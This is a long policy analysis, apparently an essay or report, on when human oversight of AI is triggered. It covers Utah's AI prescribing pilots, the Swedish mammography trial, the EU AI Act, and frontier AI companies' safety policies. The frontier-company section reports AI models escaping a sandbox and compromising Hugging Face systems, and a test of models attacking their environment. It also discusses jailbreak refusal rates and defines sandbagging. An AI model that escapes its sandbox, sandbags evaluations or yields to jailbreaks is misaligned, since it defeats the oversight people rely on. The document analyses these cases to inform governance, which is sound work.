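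An agent that suggested renewals and showed its reasons might therefore avoid FDA review, while one that sent them by itself would not. Under the exemption, a doctor's ability to check the advice substitutes for testing it before sale, so the exemption gives little protection if doctors don't check.

### Utah's graduated release

Utah has begun to let AI systems prescribe, with less supervision as experience grows. In October 2026, Nolla Health started a pilot in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state added two other pilots at about the same time, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

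*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the three stages of the acne pilot. The right-hand column uses the rule of three to show what a perfect record would establish if each patient counts as one trial and the reviewers notice every error.

| Patients | What the doctor does | Highest error rate still plausible after a perfect record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
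| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | About 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | About 0.6%, or 1 in 167, counting all 500 |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These numbers are large enough to expose a bad system. If the AI made a mistake with one patient in 20, it would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through the first stage of 100 patients without a mistake. If it made one mistake in 100 patients, that chance would be 37%, but its chance of getting through the first 500 patients would be less than 1%. At one mistake in 1,000, however, the chance of a perfect record after 500 patients is 61%, and at one in 10,000 it is 95%. The pilot therefore does little to distinguish a fairly safe system from a very safe one before the doctor stops reviewing every case.

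Doctors also miss errors. If they noticed only half of them, the AI's error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2% even if they found no errors in 500 patients. The uncertainty is greater for specific groups because each includes fewer patients. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 25 of the 500 patients were pregnant and the AI treated all 25 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for pregnant patients would still be about 11%.

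Weekly sampling can also be slow to detect new errors. Suppose the AI treats 400 people a week, the doctor checks 20 of them, and a software update raises the error rate to 2%. Each week's sample then has a 33% chance of containing an error, so it would take about three weeks on average to find one. By then, about 24 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Automatically returning to full review after each update would catch the problem sooner.

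These limits seem reasonable for acne creams. The AI can choose only from a short list, and most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated until the patient stopped the cream or saw a doctor. The same numbers would be much too small for a drug such as warfarin, where one error can kill. Utah had already allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines, with doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Even if doctors found no errors in those 250, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, more than a hundred times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the prescription example.

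Nolla's stages end after a fixed number of patients. Unless the state or the company adds another condition, review would be reduced by the same amount after three mistakes as after none. It would be better to specify beforehand how many mistakes, and of what kind, would keep the doctor reviewing. Utah can waive its own rules on who may prescribe, but not federal law on medical devices.

### Mammography and the second radiologist

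A much larger study in Sweden tested whether AI could be used to identify which cases need more human attention. Two radiologists usually read every mammogram there. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who made all decisions about whom to call back.

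Gommers and colleagues reported the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. With AI, radiologists found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it. The false alarm rate was about the same in both groups. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. This is close to the reduction expected from the design, since giving one scan in ten a second reader means 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200.

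Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not necessarily better. The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Many of these are fast-growing, and some are cancers that radiologists missed. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000).

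That is a 12% reduction, but it could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat AI screening as no worse than the normal procedure if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result just met this condition. An 18% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women. The trial therefore supports withdrawing the second radiologist from most scans, but it doesn't show that doing so reduces interval cancers.

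Gommers and colleagues also reported that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Each percentage is the share found at screening out of all cancers found at screening or in the interval afterward. That total was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. AI probably helped radiologists find some cancers earlier, and perhaps some that would never have caused symptoms. Those extra cancers raise the percentage, so the higher percentage is weaker evidence of a health benefit than a clear fall in interval cancers would have been.

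This trial is still the best evidence in medicine for setting the amount of human review by risk. Scans with high risk scores got a second human reader, and every scan had at least one. That one reader matters because a risk score does not measure uncertainty. The software could give a low score to a tumour unlike anything in its training data, and only the radiologist could then catch it. The trial did not test screening without a radiologist.

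The trial also used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists in one country, so hospitals that differ in these respects would need to check their own results. It does not settle whether radiologists lose skill after years of working with AI, and it cannot show how much of the improvement in detection came from the marks on the scans rather than from the choice of which scans to read twice.

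### Articles 9 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes general duties on high-risk AI systems, which include much of the AI in medical devices. Article 9 sets a test of acceptable residual risk similar to the one in the Medical Device Regulation, and it also sets the order in which risk must be reduced. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its name) must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and then inform and train users.

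Like ISO 14971, the article gives no number, but it requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. The supplier of the prescription agent could not run 3,000 tests and then decide that two harmful renewals were few enough. However, the supplier could choose a lenient threshold at the start, and the article does not specify how confident the supplier must be that the agent meets it.

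Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to prevent or reduce risks, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product or specify what the deployer, such as a hospital, has to do. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to override the system and stop it safely.

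For most systems, this means someone must be able to intervene, but they need not approve each action. An insulin pump could comply without its wearer approving 288 adjustments a day, provided the wearer could see what it was doing and safely take over. A radiologist must be free to disregard an AI risk score. The prescription agent could send renewals without approval if a doctor had a real chance to cancel them, but that might not be proportionate to the risk of a drug that can kill before anyone reads the record.

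The EU AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, by requiring two people to confirm each match separately. If each person wrongly accepted 10% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. If they relied on the same blurred photographs, and half of the false matches that fooled the first person also fooled the second, 5% would get through. The rule exempts some policing and border uses, where a false match can do great harm.

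No similar rule applies to medical AI, even though two people already read most mammograms in many European countries. The Swedish trial suggests that not having such a rule is reasonable, because a legal duty to have two people read every scan would have ruled out a procedure that found more cancers with far fewer readings. But this evidence covers only one task, and getting it required a trial of about 106,000 women.

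The Act also covers systems already in use. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. "Reason to consider" is a lower bar than proof, so a hospital could not wait until patients had come to harm, but it does require a specific reason for concern. The provider has to show before sale that the risk is acceptable, but afterwards the hospital may keep using the system until there is a reason to doubt it.

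### Application dates and the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, including medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A medical device counts as high-risk under the Annex I rules if it needs an outside assessment and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it.

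For systems already on sale by those dates, the duties apply only after a significant change to their design. A hospital could therefore buy a new unit of an old model in 2029 without Article 14 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For AI that developers retrain often, whether the duties apply will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

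The amendment could also narrow the duties for medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where manufacturers may follow parts of another product law instead of certain articles of the AI Act, including Articles 9 and 14. It can allow this only if the other law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Article 9 is an obvious candidate for replacement, because the Medical Device Regulation already has similar wording on residual risk. The case for replacing Article 14 is weaker, because the general requirements for devices contain no comparable duty to let people override and stop the system.

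The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly, and the EU would have to add any such requirements to device law. The EU made the same change for machinery in 2026, but it also required the Commission to write matching safety requirements that apply by August 2028. The Spanish medical news site Redacción Médica reports in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the European Parliament will vote on the device reform in December 2026. If the change becomes law without a similar requirement for medical devices, European patients could have no general legal guarantee that someone can override the AI involved in their treatment.

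## What do frontier AI companies do when they cannot rule out a danger?

Device regulators judge a product by its stated use, but a frontier model has no single use, so its developer must ask what the model would allow people to do or could do by itself. The largest developers have written their own policies that set capability thresholds in advance.

Companies often cannot tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Suppose the threshold is solving 55% of a class of expert hacking tasks, and a new model solves 50 of 100 sample tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so the model could be above or below the threshold. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, the company would treat the threshold as crossed because the test has not shown that the model is below it, whereas a company that waits for proof would carry on as before. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,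 applied this standard to biology in May 2025, and OpenAI applied it to hacking in August 2026.

### Anthropic and biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force that May, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It included better protection against theft of the model and classifiers that screen questions and answers for dangerous content.

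Since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the next threshold. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make that case for biology. It activated ASL-3 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

Later evidence did not settle the matter. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached the threshold for known weapons, but this is little evidence of whether Opus 4 had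 reached it 16 months earlier.

The precaution was reasonable even if Opus 4 was harmless. Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and it could still sell the model. Suppose such safeguards cost $20 million a year and would stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and do $100 billion of damage. They would be worth their cost if the yearly chance of such an attack without them was above 1 in 2,500, and nobody could have shown that the chance was lower than that.

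The standard works less well as a long-term trigger. Once models pass all the quick tests, those tests can't rule out danger from any later model, so the trigger stays on permanently. That is tolerable when the consequence is a filter, but a halt in development would last until someone devised better tests or safeguards.

### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's case began with an accident in which models escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the accident in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Astra, a model still in development, was not involved.

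On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement.

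OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

Doubt about Astra was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links a two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's, to the Hugging Face incident. The company used the pause to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the incident and the doubt as reasons for slowing down. By then the two-week pause in reinforcement learning was over, but the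 largest planned run was still on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model behaved as intended. Many other Astra workloads also remained paused. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, a program that runs code from web pages. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser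 to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra, with its safeguards off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network unaided. The institute said this result supported the Critical rating.

OpenAI confirmed the suspicion within 25 days. It resumed work because it judged its safeguards good enough for a model that might be Critical, so the evidence for those safeguards matters most.

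That evidence is encouraging but limited. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. But refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. Someone who made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts.

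OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol attempted this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. If there had been 100 runs, the upper bound on Astra's rate would be 3% by the rule of three. The test is closely modelled on one past failure, so it provides less evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

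None of OpenAI's three announcements gave a numerical threshold that the evidence had to meet before training could resume. OpenAI chose the conditions, judged that it had met them and restarted the run. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

### The three policies compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the thresholds OpenAI applied to Astra. The Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 and has since updated it to version 3.1.

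| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | An early-warning level set below each critical capability level |
| Unclear evidence | Developers should make a strong argument for safety; expected acceleration counts as well as observed | Overall judgement; has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed when unable to rule it out | The early warning leaves room for error and leads to a closer assessment |
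| What it covers | Reports on released models and some internal ones; a duty to delay development or release only in certain competitive situations | High: release, with security during development. Critical: development as well | External release, and large-scale internal use for some research capabilities |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a trust must also approve some decisions | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |
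| Can rivals' conduct relax it? | Yes | Yes, under three conditions | Partly, since some safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |

OpenAI has the strictest written rule. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 it halted only part of Astra's development. The rule allows this on a generous reading, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical and was already introducing stricter controls. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the revision. It was therefore working out the standard when a model that needed it already existed and each day of delay was to its disadvantage, which setting thresholds in advance was supposed to prevent.

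OpenAI also does not present the cannot-rule-out standard as a rule for every case. Its Frontier Governance Framework says the company has used the standard "out of an abundance of caution". OpenAI is more definite about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model can and does sandbag, testers must either find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

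Anthropic's current policy has no general rule for dangers the company cannot rule out. The nearest equivalent is a recommendation that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This places the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic commits to it only in certain situations. For example, the company must delay development and release if it has built, or will soon build, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make the argument or no longer has a significant lead.

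Doubt has the opposite effect here from the one it had in May 2025. If Anthropic can't tell whether a rival is close behind, it doesn't have clear evidence of a lead, so its duty to delay doesn't apply. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It can still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so. A second commitment requires Anthropic to at least match its competitors' precautions if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. This commitment also depends on knowledge about rivals that Anthropic may not have.

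OpenAI's rule on rivals is narrower. The company can lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of harmful requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its filters' rate fall to 80% if the attackers it would have blocked would use the rival's model anyway. This reasoning is sound for one company at one moment, but if several companies follow it in turn, each reduction can make the next one look harmless.

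All three companies ultimately judge their own models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can decide without the group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Requiring their approval is a useful check because this is the most tempting argument for going ahead.

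### Why Anthropic replaced its unilateral commitments

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy containing that threshold. Under the old version, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises only the former.

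Anthropic gave three reasons. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous test results made a weak public case. Governments had also moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness. Finally, one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

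Its main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace of development and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The total risk could then rise.

Whether a pause by Anthropic would raise the total risk depends on how rivals respond. Suppose Anthropic's work adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and other companies' work adds three. If a pause removed Anthropic's one point but increased the others' contribution to three and a half, the total would still fall. The pause would increase the total only if it raised the others' contribution by more than one point. That could happen if customers and researchers moved to a reckless competitor, but Anthropic has not published an estimate showing that it would. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it feared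 had not yet arisen, and says it wanted to prepare for it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they rely largely on Anthropic's own account. On balance, GovAI still prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic was always free to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not adopt similar commitments.

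That defence is fair, but it also confirms that the old commitment did little to bind the company. A promise to stop is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it reached the levels where it expected stopping to be hard. GovAI's point about honesty is stronger. If Anthropic would not have kept the promise, governments would have been better off knowing they needed a law than relying on the promise.

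METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, one of the risk reports that replaced the commitment. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a staff survey on the use of models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. Reviews like this expose weak arguments, but METR has no power to stop a model.

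### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It meets this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be a substantial cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

A doubling means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise see in two. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in how efficiently developers use it, for a ninefold gain in total. Twice that pace would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on factors such as computing power. Anthropic must also think it likely that the trend, if it continues, will accelerate further.

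The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expected doublings matters because by the time an acceleration can be measured in a finished model, the research that caused it is already over. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it told them that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment was about a single model, while the statement to investors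 was about the direction of the company's research.

METR had just examined the same question with access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

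The broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the study, examining test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

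The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. The threshold of 2 is well inside both ranges. A company that waited for proof would need the lower end to pass 2, and it is still well below that. Under a cannot-rule-out standard, the company would have crossed the threshold as soon as the upper end passed 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible compared with this uncertainty, so the choice of standard matters much more here than a slightly better measurement.

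Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation of acceleration. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic has not specified which models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

This trigger is unusually cautious because it counts expected progress, but its consequences are mild. Under Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold leads to ambitious security projects, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. The company has to stop or slow down only if one of the competitive situations applies. The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly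 capable model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it, so it is unclear whether the November decision makes outside review compulsory before a stronger model arrives.

### Safety margins in the EU code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies to plan for uncertainty before they see the results. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful models, which could pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

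For each such risk, a company must set out in advance how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. It usually does this by defining measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. When it applies these tiers, it must include a safety margin that allows for three possibilities: the model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, and the safeguards may work less well than expected, for instance because someone finds a way around them.

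Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release with current safeguards if it can solve 50% of a set of expert hacking tasks. A new model solves 38%. With earlier models, better tools added about 8 percentage points in the year after release, and outside testers typically got 6 points more than the company's own team. The sampling error is 4 points. Adding all three to the result gives 56%, so the company should treat the model as over the limit. This is cautious, because all three are unlikely to reach their full size together. But a company that used no margin would release a model that could well pass the company's limit within months.

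A margin is easier to check than a case-by-case decision that a threshold "cannot be ruled out". The company sets the margin before it knows how a particular model performs, and an auditor can later compare the 8 points the company allowed with the actual improvement. OpenAI presents its cannot-rule-out decisions as an example of such a margin, but they would be easier to check if it also published the margin's size.

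The code doesn't set a size for the margin either, requiring only that it be appropriate. Under the code, a company may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take suitable measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. The company makes this decision itself but must justify it to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI also records the conditions under which its justification would stop being valid, much as Dykstra's register sets an end for each accepted unknown.

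Company policies are probably not precise enough for this. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries, and gave scores from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve substantially just by copying competitors. Most companies had set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability level at which they would pause development.

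These scores rate companies' written policies, and a company may act more or less carefully than its policy suggests. Several companies have also rewritten their policies since they were scored. The missing pause levels matter more than the total scores, because a company that hasn't set one has to decide whether to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

### Proposals for shared triggers

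If fear of rivals weakens these policies, a trigger that applies to every company would remove much of the problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

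The waiting period would apply even if nobody had proved that a model is dangerous or had a specific suspicion about it. Its value depends on what people could learn in that time. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was, and METR took 77 days to assess Anthropic. A wait of 60 to 90 days is therefore about long enough for tests of hacking ability or a review by outsiders with good access. It is too short for most laboratory trials in biology, since Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis.

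The wait would also slow research. A company that produced two much stronger models a year would be unable to use its best model for research for 120 to 180 days. It could still sell the model or use it for other work, and safety testing could continue. But if a foreign competitor not bound by the law were six months behind, two 90-day waits could use up the company's lead, unless the competitor depended on copying the company's progress.

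OpenAI has called for a less restrictive measure, common safety checks across the industry. It is already working with other companies on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. With such a scale, a regulator could compare Astra's 91.5% refusal rate with a rival's, which is impossible while each company writes its own tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Common measurements would not stop any model by themselves, but no one could enforce a shared trigger without them.

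Companies that coordinate on slowing down may break competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A private agreement on release dates raises more concern than shared test methods, which leave each company free to compete. A waiting period set by law raises the least concern, since the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal.

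David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, Axios reported in December 2026. Compulsory assessments and resident evaluators could have this effect, because a company with billions in revenue can afford them far more easily than a new competitor can. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would mostly restrain the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. But if those companies defined what counts as a "much stronger" model, they could set the threshold just above the model they were about to build and avoid the wait.

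## Does having a person able to intervene make a system safer?

A trigger for human intervention reduces risk only if the person who intervenes does better than the system would have done alone. Lawmakers and companies mostly assume that the person will. In the prescription example, the doctor's power to cancel renewals let the supplier claim the same level of safety with a tenth of the evidence it would otherwise have needed. If the doctor misses most errors, or cancels good renewals along with bad ones, that smaller amount of evidence does not support the claim.

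### What people can add

Testing leaves especially large gaps for agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions, and that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most organisations can afford. A person who is present may notice what the tests missed. The doctor might know that a patient sounded confused on the phone last week, which isn't in the record the agent reads.

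People also make different mistakes from machines, so even a mediocre reviewer can help. A doctor who misses 40% of the agent's errors still stops the other 60% from reaching a patient. And a doctor can explain a decision to the patient and be held responsible for it, which the agent can't.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when people have better information than the software uses but too little power over it. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the nose seemed dangerously high, but it relied on only one of two sensors. In October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered the program more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Two cockpit switches would have disabled MCAS, but Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manual. A day earlier, another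 crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely.

After the crash, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reminded pilots of the switches and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that adjusts the tail. They switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died.

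Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator. Boeing therefore relied on pilots to override the fault even though its own evidence suggested they would be too slow. The redesigned program compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the controls.

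### When the machine is right

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and some of his warning equipment was out of service for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the jet's automatic collision warning system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb. The cargo plane's TCAS issued an instruction to descend.

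The cargo crew followed the machine and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. They collided less than a minute after the controller's first instruction, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

The planes would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. TCAS units coordinate their advice, so if one crew does the opposite of what its unit advises, the other crew can collide with it by following its own unit's advice. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The German investigators found that the international rules on what pilots should do when TCAS advice conflicts with a controller's instruction were incomplete and partly contradictory.

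In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules to require pilots to follow a TCAS warning even if a controller says otherwise. Only the pilot can now override the warning, and only if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example if a climb would stall the plane.

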